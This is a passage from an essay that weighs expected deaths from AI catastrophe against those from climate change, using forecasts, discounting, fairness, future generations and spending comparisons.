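Nordhaus also argues that the tails are thinner than Weitzman assumed. He uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to put an upper limit of about 12°C on climate sensitivity. He then finds that large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 follow a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. Even with a fatter tail, with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than they normally are.

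The countries in his second test that suffered a collapse could still trade with others and receive aid from them. If the whole world collapsed, there would be nobody outside to help, so the tail for worldwide disasters may be fatter than the one he measured.

Weitzman's 2011 article mainly argues that the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check, even after an economist sets some upper limit on the harm. He calls the infinity in his theorem a "side show". His 2009 formula shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that civilisation ends, close to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people should give up as much as 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 times, roughly the value that studies put on a single life, the figure falls to 33%.

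The theorem applies to AI as much as to climate change. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among comparable dangers but thought climate change the most worrying, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He reasoned that astronomers have good records of asteroids, and countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, whereas nobody has ever seen the planet respond to so much carbon dioxide so fast. By that reasoning, AI is now at least as worrying, because there is even less experience to learn from. Weitzman also assumed a 1% chance of more than 20°C of eventual warming, which now looks far too high.

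### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If there is no limit to how large a loss can be, even an extremely unlikely one can dominate the expected total. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

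If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised him more. All the numbers are finite, so the puzzle is separate from the paradoxes of infinity that arise in Pascal's wager about God, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains.

Forecasts of extinction from AI differ from Pascal's case in two ways. First, the probability is far higher. The superforecasters' 0.38%, or 1 in 263, is about 38 trillion times Pascal's odds. An American's lifetime odds of dying in a road crash are roughly 1 in 100, and people take precautions against that. Second, the loss is limited as long as the count includes only people alive at the time. At Pascal's odds, even the death of all 10 billion people would add only a millionth of an expected death, so very unlikely dangers can't dominate the total.

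A better objection is that the forecasts have little evidence behind them. Kent recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been more than 3 in a million, and that the calculated risk came out slightly lower. The scientists' analysis contains no such estimate, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later suggested that Compton had made up the number on the spot. Forecasters in a tournament at least discussed their estimates for months, but nobody can check those estimates against past extinctions. If James Fodor's far lower estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is right, that risk hardly affects the ranking.

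One proposed remedy is to ignore any probability below a fixed cutoff, but the result then depends on the period chosen. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would be included in the ranking. Expressed as a yearly risk, it is about 1 in 20,000 and would be excluded. A 1% chance of a climate disaster by 2100 is about 1 in 7,500 a year, so it would be included either way.

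Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a more realistic mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that everyday actions have some tiny chance of changing humanity's long-term future. Here the tiny probability is the chance that one person's action makes the difference, which can be tiny even when the probability of the danger itself is not. One reply on the EA Forum is that voting has the same feature, and people don't usually regard voters as victims of a mugging.

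### When nobody knows the odds

Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A roulette wheel involves risk. Most forecasts of disaster from AI involve ambiguity, as do forecasts of a worldwide food collapse.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single belief about the second urn explains this, because if red has less than a 50% chance there, black must have more.

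Expected deaths don't distinguish between known and unknown odds. A danger that is equally likely to carry no risk or a 6% risk has the same expected toll as one with a known 3% risk. Anyone who thinks unknown odds are worse in themselves will want to add something to the first danger's toll. Weitzman thinks that may be unnecessary for catastrophes with no clear limit on the damage, because uncertainty about the odds already raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes and so makes the danger look worse.

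In a 2007 article on catastrophic harm, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when officials can't put probabilities on a catastrophe, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that they should consider what they would give up by doing so and whether it would create other grave dangers. He rejects the broad precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might do serious harm, because precautions can do harm too. Banning nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal.

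Ranking dangers by their worst possible outcome, regardless of probability, does not clearly place either AI or warming first. AI's worst outcome is extinction, so AI ranks first unless warming could also cause extinction, however improbably, in which case the two rank equally.

A milder version of the rule compares the range of estimates and gives some extra weight to the worst. The estimates of expected deaths discussed earlier run from 12 million to 2 billion for AI, and from 26 to 100 million for climate change under current policies. With 1% of the weight on the highest estimate and the rest on the lowest, AI scores 32 million and climate change 27 million. But climate change ranks first if the top of Pearce and Parncutt's range for 2°C, 10 billion deaths, counts as a credible estimate. The rule gives the most influence to the most alarming estimate, so it works only if people have already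 agreed which estimates to take seriously.

Kent prefers a fixed limit on risk. He calculates that an experiment's chance of ending humanity must be no higher than about 1 in a million billion per year to match the standards regulators apply to radiation. AI and climate change both exceed that limit by a factor of millions or more, even on the low estimates from the superforecasters for AI and Halstead for climate change. The limit is useful for deciding whether to run an optional experiment, but it can't rank two dangers that both exceed it.

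### People who have not been born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he suggests that most people think the opposite. Survivors of the first war might rebuild, and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. If nobody survives, all later generations are lost too.

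Expected deaths don't include the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. In a world of 10 billion, a war that killed 99% of people would cause 9.9 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would add only 100 million to that count.

Counting future lives makes an enormous difference. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion people in each century. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion future lives. At the superforecasters' odds of extinction from AI, the expected loss is 380 billion lives. Halstead's best guess is that climate change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe. If we treat that as its chance of causing extinction, the expected loss is 1 billion lives. Including 40 million deaths from heat would barely affect the ranking.

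The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this reasoning. One of his arguments uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century:

V = v × (1 − r) / r

Here v is the value of one century and V is the expected value of the whole future. If r is 1 in 6, Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe in the coming century, V is only 5v. Removing all of this century's risk adds just v, because the same dangers return in the next century. People who think the risk is very high therefore have less reason to expect the vast future that would make extinction so bad. Thorstad also points out that such calculations often assume huge future populations, although birth rates tend to fall as people grow richer.

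Defenders of Parfit's view reply that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. In that case V could still be enormous. Thorstad responds that this claim needs evidence, and there is little so far.

Thorstad's criticism greatly reduces the effect of counting future people, but even on his pessimistic assumptions, counting them would still raise AI's expected toll relative to that of climate change. If humanity would otherwise last five more centuries, with 10 billion people in each, extinction would mean the loss of 60 billion lives instead of 10 billion. The superforecasters' total for AI would then rise from 55 million to about 245 million, around six times the 40 million temperature deaths.

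Some philosophers think we have strong reasons to make people's lives go well, but no duty to ensure that more people exist. On that view, losing the last 1% of humanity would be bad because 100 million people would die, and the absence of later generations would add little or nothing to the harm.

People who care only about those alive at the time of the disaster still have good reason to worry about AI. Expected deaths are 390 million on the experts' odds and 55 million on the superforecasters', and neither figure includes anyone born afterward. But people with this view would need to accept something like the experts' odds to conclude that AI is clearly the greater danger.

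### Who dies, and who caused it

A total also doesn't show who the victims are. About 91% of the additional deaths from temperature that the Climate Impact Lab projects for 2050 are in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The United States has emitted about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry since 1750, while Africa has emitted about 3%. When a farmer in Niger dies of heat, the cause is largely fuel burned by other people, who kept most of the benefits.

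Many people think that makes the death worse than one from a natural disaster, or at least gives the emitters a stronger duty to prevent it. A sum of deaths can include this view by giving some deaths extra weight. Suppose each death in a poorer country counts w times. If AI would kill rich and poor alike, and half of the world's people live in the poorer countries, the scores in millions are:

Climate change: 40 × (0.09 + 0.91w)

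AI: 55 × (0.5 + 0.5w)

The scores are equal when w is about 2.7, so someone who counts each death in a poorer country as three would rank climate change above AI on the superforecasters' odds. If the experts' figure of 390 million replaces the 55 million, AI ranks higher at any weight.

Fairness also matters for AI. A few companies are exposing billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, and many of those people will see little of the profit. Kent makes a similar complaint about the collider, where the laboratory chose the physicists who judged whether the risk was acceptable. He wants experts with no stake in an experiment to take part in that decision. Still, it is easier to show that climate change is unfair, because people are already dying from it.

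### Deaths now, deaths later and recovery

Economists usually give less weight to losses that arrive later. At a discount rate of d, a loss t years from now counts as 1 / (1 + d)ᵗ of the same loss today. In 2006, Nicholas Stern's review for the British government used a rate of about 1.4% and called for rapid cuts in emissions. Nordhaus objected that this rate was far below the return people earn on investments. *Discounting Nordhaus* replies that taking the rate from financial markets amounts to letting the owners of capital decide how much the future matters.

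The dispute over the discount rate is about money, which, unlike lives, people can invest so that it grows. Weitzman argues that for harms money can't easily make up for, such as damage to health, the rate should reflect only how much less people care about something just because it happens later. He thinks that, ethically, this difference should be close to zero.

The table shows how discounting would change the totals if climate deaths rose steadily from zero in 2025 until 2100. For AI, the expected deaths are based on the tournament's odds for 2050 and 2100 and spread evenly within each period. On the superforecasters' odds, 10 million of the 55 million expected deaths come before 2050.

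| Discount rate | Temperature deaths | AI, superforecasters' odds | AI, experts' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 million | 55 million | 390 million |
| 1.4% | 21 million | 31 million | 249 million |
| 4% | 7 million | 14 million | 135 million |

Giving less weight to later deaths raises AI's rank relative to climate change, because more of the climate deaths come late in the century. Without this discounting, there is no obvious reason to stop counting in 2100. On the moderate emissions path, Carleton and colleagues' results imply about 1.1 million temperature deaths a year by then. Another century at that rate would add 110 million deaths. AI could also kill people after 2100, but the tournament did not cover those deaths.

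How quickly people die also matters. Forty million deaths over 75 years average about half a million a year, less than 1% of all deaths in the world, and schools, farms and governments carry on. If a billion people died in one year, many of those who run power stations and hospitals would be among them, and survivors might struggle to rebuild. Expected deaths include any further deaths that follow, but not the permanent loss of what people had built.

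Slow dangers seem to offer more time to respond. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, suggests that people's dread of a danger depends on how fast it unfolds and whether they can monitor it in time to act. He fears that if AI systems begin to build their successors, people may not be able to follow the process fast enough to notice a threat.

But a slow danger can also be hard to reverse. Weitzman cites a study suggesting that if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. People can stop using an AI system far more quickly, as long as they still control it. Warming is harder to undo, but people might have less time to prevent an AI catastrophe, and fewer might be left to recover from it.

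### Which way each consideration moves the ranking

| Consideration | Moves the ranking towards |
|---|---|
| Years of life lost | AI |
| Extra weight for very large disasters | AI |
| Future generations | AI, by a wide margin if humanity would otherwise last a long time |
| Discounting later deaths | AI, slightly |
| Fairness to people who emitted little | Climate change |
| Counting deaths after 2100 | Climate change, though AI has no matching forecast |
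| Trusting only well-measured deaths | Climate change |
| Fat tails | Either |
| Avoiding the worst outcome when the odds are unknown | Either, depending on which estimates are credible |
| Chance of reversal and recovery | Either |

To compare the dangers fairly, people must apply each of these considerations to all of them. Those who leave out extinction from AI because the odds are poorly supported should also leave out the 1% chance that warming kills 2 billion people. Those who count future generations when assessing AI should also count the people whom warming will kill after 2100.

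Value judgments matter most when the expected death totals are close. On the superforecasters' odds, tripling the weight of deaths in poorer countries puts climate change first, while counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives AI a clear lead. On the experts' odds, AI leads by nearly ten to one before any such adjustment, so the main way to reverse the ranking is to reject those odds.

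## Does the ranking decide where money and attention should go?

Where the next dollar should go depends on each danger's expected deaths, how hard it is to reduce, and how much money it already gets. An extra dollar could easily prevent more deaths if spent on AI safety than on climate change, because AI safety gets so much less money. But this is true only if the safety work succeeds, and nobody has measured whether it does.

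### Size, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is one of several groups that compare problems by splitting the value of an extra dollar into three parts:

deaths averted per extra dollar = D × k × (1 / S)

D is the expected deaths from the danger. S is what people already spend on reducing it, so 1/S measures neglectedness. Tractability, k, is the share of those deaths that doubling the spending would prevent if every new dollar worked as well as the first. Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the cheapest and most promising work first, which leaves less of it for those who arrive later.

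Suppose one danger will kill 100 million people, the world spends $1 trillion on it, and doubling that spending would prevent 10% of the deaths. A second danger will kill 10 million people, the world spends $1 billion on it, and doubling that would prevent only 1% of the deaths. At those rates, another $1 million would prevent 10 deaths from the first danger and 100 from the second. The next dollar should therefore go to the smaller danger, but the whole budget should not. If spending on the smaller danger rose to $10 billion and doubling it would still prevent 1% of the deaths, another $1 million would prevent only 10 deaths there too.

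The formula is misleading where later money works better than early money. Each doubling of the number of solar panels ever made has cut their price by about 20%, so the governments that subsidised expensive panels 20 years ago made them cheaper for everyone who bought later. A problem may also be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it.

### Spending on each danger

The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, and its early figure for 2024 is above $2 trillion. Most of this paid for things like solar farms, electric cars and railways, which buyers wanted partly for reasons other than the climate. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that foundations and individuals gave far less towards cutting emissions in 2023, between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion.

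Nobody keeps comparable accounts for AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since, and donations now probably total between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars a year. Governments add more through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and it is hard to say what should count, because safety work such as training a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

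Chatonsky (2026, *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*) calls the gap an ethical failure as well as a policy problem, because the world has identified two dangers to civilisation and takes only one seriously. The size of the gap depends on which spending is compared. The table assumes 60 million expected deaths from climate change, which is within the earlier range for temperature and hunger, and either 55 million or 390 million from AI. The AI spending figures are rough guesses. The last two columns show how many times more tractable climate change would have to be for an extra dollar spent on it to prevent as many deaths as an extra dollar spent on AI risk.

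| Spending compared, per year | Ratio | Superforecasters' odds for AI | Experts' odds for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance ($2 trillion) and all AI safety ($500 million) | 4,000 | 3,700 | 26,000 |
| Climate donations ($12 billion) and AI safety donations ($200 million) | 60 | 55 | 390 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, since it leaves out people who bought an electric car because they needed a car. The first row's ratio would also fall from 4,000 to under 400 if AI companies' own safety work were worth another $5 billion a year.

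Some parts of the climate problem are neglected too. The UN Environment Programme estimated that developing countries received $26 billion in international public money in 2023 to adapt to a warmer climate, and will need at least $310 billion a year by 2035. An extra dollar spent on heat warnings or cooling in Niger probably prevents many more deaths than one spent on a solar farm that investors in Spain would have built anyway.

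### Why 80,000 Hours ranks climate change below AI

In a detailed 2022 assessment, 80,000 Hours guessed that warming has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction by itself, and at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to it indirectly by making other dangers worse. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the risk it assigned to nuclear war or pandemics. It also noted that the world was already spending more than $600 billion a year on climate change. It still encourages some people to work on the problem, especially on neglected technologies, but it ranks AI first. Its ranking gives extinction extra weight because it counts future generations.

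Critics mainly object to how it treats the indirect risk. Nothing ties the size of that risk to the size of the direct one, so the factor of ten is a guess. Warming could push nuclear powers towards war even if it were almost incapable of killing everyone by itself. Critics also worry more about sudden shocks to the food supply than about average harvests, which most projections describe.

80,000 Hours argued that someone who fears climate change will make pandemics worse should usually work on pandemics directly. It compared this to a company losing money, which may need to fix its culture if many parts of the business are failing for different reasons, but should fix each part separately if only a few are failing. Critics reply that direct work is not always the most effective. For example, whether AI turns out to be safe might depend more on relations between the United States and China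 in 2035 than on any technical research.

Defenders of the ranking answer that great powers fight over status, over territory such as Taiwan, or because of a false alarm, and that climate change has little to do with any of these. They point out that food prices rose more between 2004 and 2011 than climate studies project for the future, and civilisation survived. Other dangers have indirect effects too. An engineered pandemic, for example, would close borders and stop trade.

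The critics are right that the factor of ten has no real support. How much this matters depends on the odds for AI. The indirect risk from warming would have to be only about four times 80,000 Hours' upper guess to match the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction, but 30 times that guess to match the experts' 3%. Even if the two risks were equal, climate change would be far less neglected than AI.

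### The case for spending on what works

The case for putting climate change first is that people know how to reduce it. Harlan contrasts solar power and electric vehicles, which are proven and widely available, with AI, where no one has yet found a way to prevent loss of control. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, argues that pressure can help with climate change, where the obstacle is a lack of will, but not with AI, where it is a lack of knowledge. He still considers AI the higher priority because it is moving faster than laws can.

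Expected warming has fallen from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.8°C now. If deaths rise linearly with warming between Bressler's two totals, that fall prevents about 35 million temperature deaths this century. The world spent roughly $10 trillion on climate finance between 2015 and 2024. Even if that spending caused the whole fall, it cost nearly $290,000 per death prevented, though it also paid for a great deal of electricity and cleaner air.

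An additional dollar could prevent many more deaths than the average dollar. In 2018, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that donations to the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that lobbies for clean energy, could prevent a tonne of emissions for about $1. At 2.8°C of warming, one death corresponds to about 7,300 tonnes, so each death prevented would cost about $7,300. A policy that cost $100 a tonne would cost about $730,000 per death prevented. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that mosquito nets prevent a death from malaria for roughly $5,000.

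The table uses these prices to show what share of AI's expected deaths $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to prevent to match each alternative.

| Alternative | Cost per death prevented | Share needed on superforecasters' odds | Share needed on experts' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | $5,000 | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Cutting emissions at $1 a tonne | $7,300 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Cutting emissions at $100 a tonne | $730,000 | 0.0025% | 0.0004% |

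To match the cheapest climate work, $1 billion would have to lower the chance of extinction from 0.38% to about 0.379% and reduce the chance of lesser catastrophes in the same proportion. That seems easy to achieve with a few years of research by thousands of people. But no test could detect so small a change, so donors would never learn whether their money had achieved it.

Money for AI safety could also do harm. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed a way to train AI systems on human feedback partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which sped up the race between AI companies. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that the danger from AI is close enough to plan for. He told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that he worries far more about millions being killed by a virus that escapes from a laboratory than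 by an AI system.

Some precautions against AI look more tractable than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics, described earlier, biology experts thought strong safeguards would lower the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. One of those safeguards is requiring companies that sell DNA to check what their customers order. The estimate is only expert opinion, but it concerns a specific measure that governments know how to enforce.

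The $1 estimate for climate lobbying is also uncertain. Founders Pledge had to guess how much the lobbyists had changed laws and how many tonnes of emissions the new laws would prevent. Solar panels are a proven technology, but the cheapest ways to prevent climate deaths depend partly on uncertain political outcomes, much like donations to AI safety.

### How institutions rank the two dangers

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in *Bigger Existential Threat Than AI*, 2023). Some readers took it as a ranking because it left out climate change. The statement is good evidence that many experts fear AI but weak evidence that they fear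 climate change less, because it named pandemics and nuclear war only as examples, and its signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts how severe various risks would be. For the next two years, they ranked extreme weather fourth and harmful outcomes of AI 30th. For the next ten years, they ranked extreme weather first, the loss of species and ecosystems second, critical changes to the Earth's systems third, and AI fifth, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. The rankings consider damage to economies and nature as well as deaths, so an expert could rate AI a severe risk because of unemployment while thinking it unlikely to kill anyone.

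In 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called climate change the defining issue of our time. On 16 September 2026, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He repeated the list to the General Assembly six days later, ABC News reported. He did not rank the threats. Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'*, asks whether each could permanently halt humanity's progress. Inequality could hardly do that, so Guterres was probably using "existential" loosely.

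### What the public thinks

Polls show that many people fear both dangers. In September 2026, the data scientist David Shor reported that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* in The Nation. *The wrong apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026) reports that 44% of Americans in Gallup's March poll worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record. These figures do not show that more people fear AI, because the first measures what people think could happen and the second measures how much they worry, and someone can think a disaster is possible but hardly ever think about it.

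Direct comparisons are rare. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, and far more chose nuclear war or climate change than AI. Most of the events that have made AI frightening happened after that survey, so the answers may have changed.

Fear of extinction also seems to do little to make people act. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Climate campaigners have a similar difficulty with distant harms. Seth Baum told Harlan that people come to see gradual changes as normal and do not want to think about them all the time. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center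 for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. If both are right, people will tend to worry too little about warming and, while AI is new, too much about AI, whatever the true size of each danger.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument over which danger deserves more attention became heated in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A few days earlier, on 4 September, *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) complained that the press had barely noticed when a Russian drone chose its own target in Ukraine and killed three civilians. Its "unscientific count" found 156 articles about hosepipe bans in the same weekend's news.

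Leah Stokes made the opposite complaint. According to Harlan, she wrote that AI was taking up everyone's attention while climate change was already killing people, and cited Europe's summer heatwaves and an avalanche in Nepal. Bhattacharya and Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, took a similar view. They called the circulating 10–25% odds of an AI catastrophe unscientific, though high enough to take seriously.

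Toby Ord's view that AI is the greater threat to human survival does not rebut her argument, because she was writing about where attention should go. But the deaths she cites support a narrower conclusion than she draws. Cutting emissions now would save hardly anyone from next summer's heat, because the warming that makes it deadly has already happened. The people dying today need shade, cooling, warnings and medical care. Emission cuts would mainly save people later in the century. Those deaths are forecasts, as deaths from AI are, but the evidence for them is much stronger.

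Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen, who studies the limits within which the planet stays stable, disputed the idea that warming, unlike AI, is a predictable danger. She told Harlan that nearly all human progress, from the Stone Age to the Renaissance, took place within a narrow range of temperatures, so nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world 2 or 3°C warmer. She warned that humanity could lose control of warming, much as AI researchers warn that it could lose control of AI. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat Bressler's totals as an upper limit, but it does not show that warming is as likely as AI to end humanity, since people may still be able to live on a planet whose climate they cannot control.

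In October 2025, Bill Gates published a long essay arguing that climate change would not wipe out humanity and that people would still be able to live well in most places. He wanted donors to judge climate spending by how much it improves lives, and to put more into health and farming in poor countries. This is close to the reasoning above about the next dollar, and the Climate Impact Lab's finding that income protects people from heat supports it. Critics replied that he had set up a false choice, since rich countries could both cut emissions and pay for vaccines. In August 2026, he published another long essay, on the dangers of AI.

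Donald Trump dismissed the warnings about AI because, he wrote, they came from the same people who had recently said climate change would end the world. Schliesser, by contrast, describes two groups that hardly overlap or talk to each other. He thinks this separation has let many societies link fear of warming with the left and centre, and fear of AI with the libertarian right. The two groups of doubters overlap more. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing claims of environmental catastrophe. They think anyone who predicts an AI disaster should spell out how it would happen, as they did with climate change. They still accept that AI can do terrible damage in the wrong hands.

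### Does one danger crowd out the other?

Critics of AI warnings have long called them a distraction. In 2023, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argued that it was better to debate real problems than to steer the public towards hypothetical ones, and that climate change was among the issues likely to lose out. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that the warnings distract from the harms of data centres and AI weapons.

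The best test so far concerns AI's own harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. In all groups, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

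The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. They included no questions about climate change, and they can't show what happens to newspaper coverage, research grants or parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this gap and cites researchers who think governments' focus on future AI risks has made documented harms less visible.

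Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who doubts many claims about AI catastrophe, used to make the distraction argument himself. In comments quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he was wrong. He thinks worry about catastrophe has not distracted either individuals or the groups that lobby for laws from AI's present harms. In his view, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have helped each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they dislike working together.

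*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and finds the causal claims weak. One premise is that talk of extinction draws hype and investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.

The covid-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to the question about climate change, because it was a new danger that competed with an old one for attention. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* tested this in three countries with surveys, news stories and Twitter posts. People paid less attention to climate change when covid dominated the news, but they did not worry about it less. Someone who has read about AI all week may have heard nothing new about warming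 and still be as concerned about it as before.

Media coverage fits that pattern only loosely. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado, which counts articles in newspapers around the world, found that climate coverage peaked in 2021 and had fallen by more than a third by 2025. AI coverage rose over the same years. But the peak came a year before ChatGPT was released, in the year of a major climate summit in Glasgow, and wars and elections have taken up space since. No study has separated the effect of AI from the effects of these other events.

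AI safety has probably taken little money from climate work. If a $500 million AI safety budget had come entirely from climate finance, it would have reduced that total by 0.025%. If all $200 million of AI safety donations had come from climate donors, their climate giving would have fallen by less than 2%. Climate finance nearly tripled between 2018 and 2023, while AI safety was also growing. Gates is the most obvious donor whose interests have shifted, and his climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, dismissed much of its policy staff in March 2025. But since then he has most clearly favoured global health.

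Political time is scarcer than money. The September meeting between Xi and Trump was expected to cover AI but probably not the climate. This is weak evidence that AI is crowding out climate change, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and would probably not have discussed it anyway. Crowding out is a stronger concern in governments that want to act on both but have few experienced diplomats. For them, work on one may also help the other. Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who will preside over the UN climate conference in November 2026, has said that the conference will cover AI's growing use of energy.

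### Policies that reduce both dangers

In March 2026, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, The Nation reported. Bill McKibben, who also wants to slow their construction, points out in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* that nobody knows how useful AI will be, and so how much electricity it will need. A halt would limit emissions and give safety researchers more time. The climate benefit would be small, since data centres cause only a tiny share of climate deaths. The safety benefit would depend on whether companies built in other countries instead, perhaps on dirtier grids. Requiring new data centres to pay for new clean power would cut emissions with less risk of driving construction abroad, but it would slow AI only a little.

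The same preparations can help in disasters with different causes. Larger grain reserves would feed people after a failed monsoon, a nuclear war or a cyberattack on ports. Laboratories that detect outbreaks early would help against an engineered virus or cholera after a flood. Water companies and grid operators that can run their equipment by hand could restore services after a hacking attack or a storm.

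Chatonsky points out that large Australian companies must now report the risks climate change poses to their business. Similar rules could require AI companies to publish how their systems behave in tests and what they spend on safety. The spending figures would replace the guesses used above.
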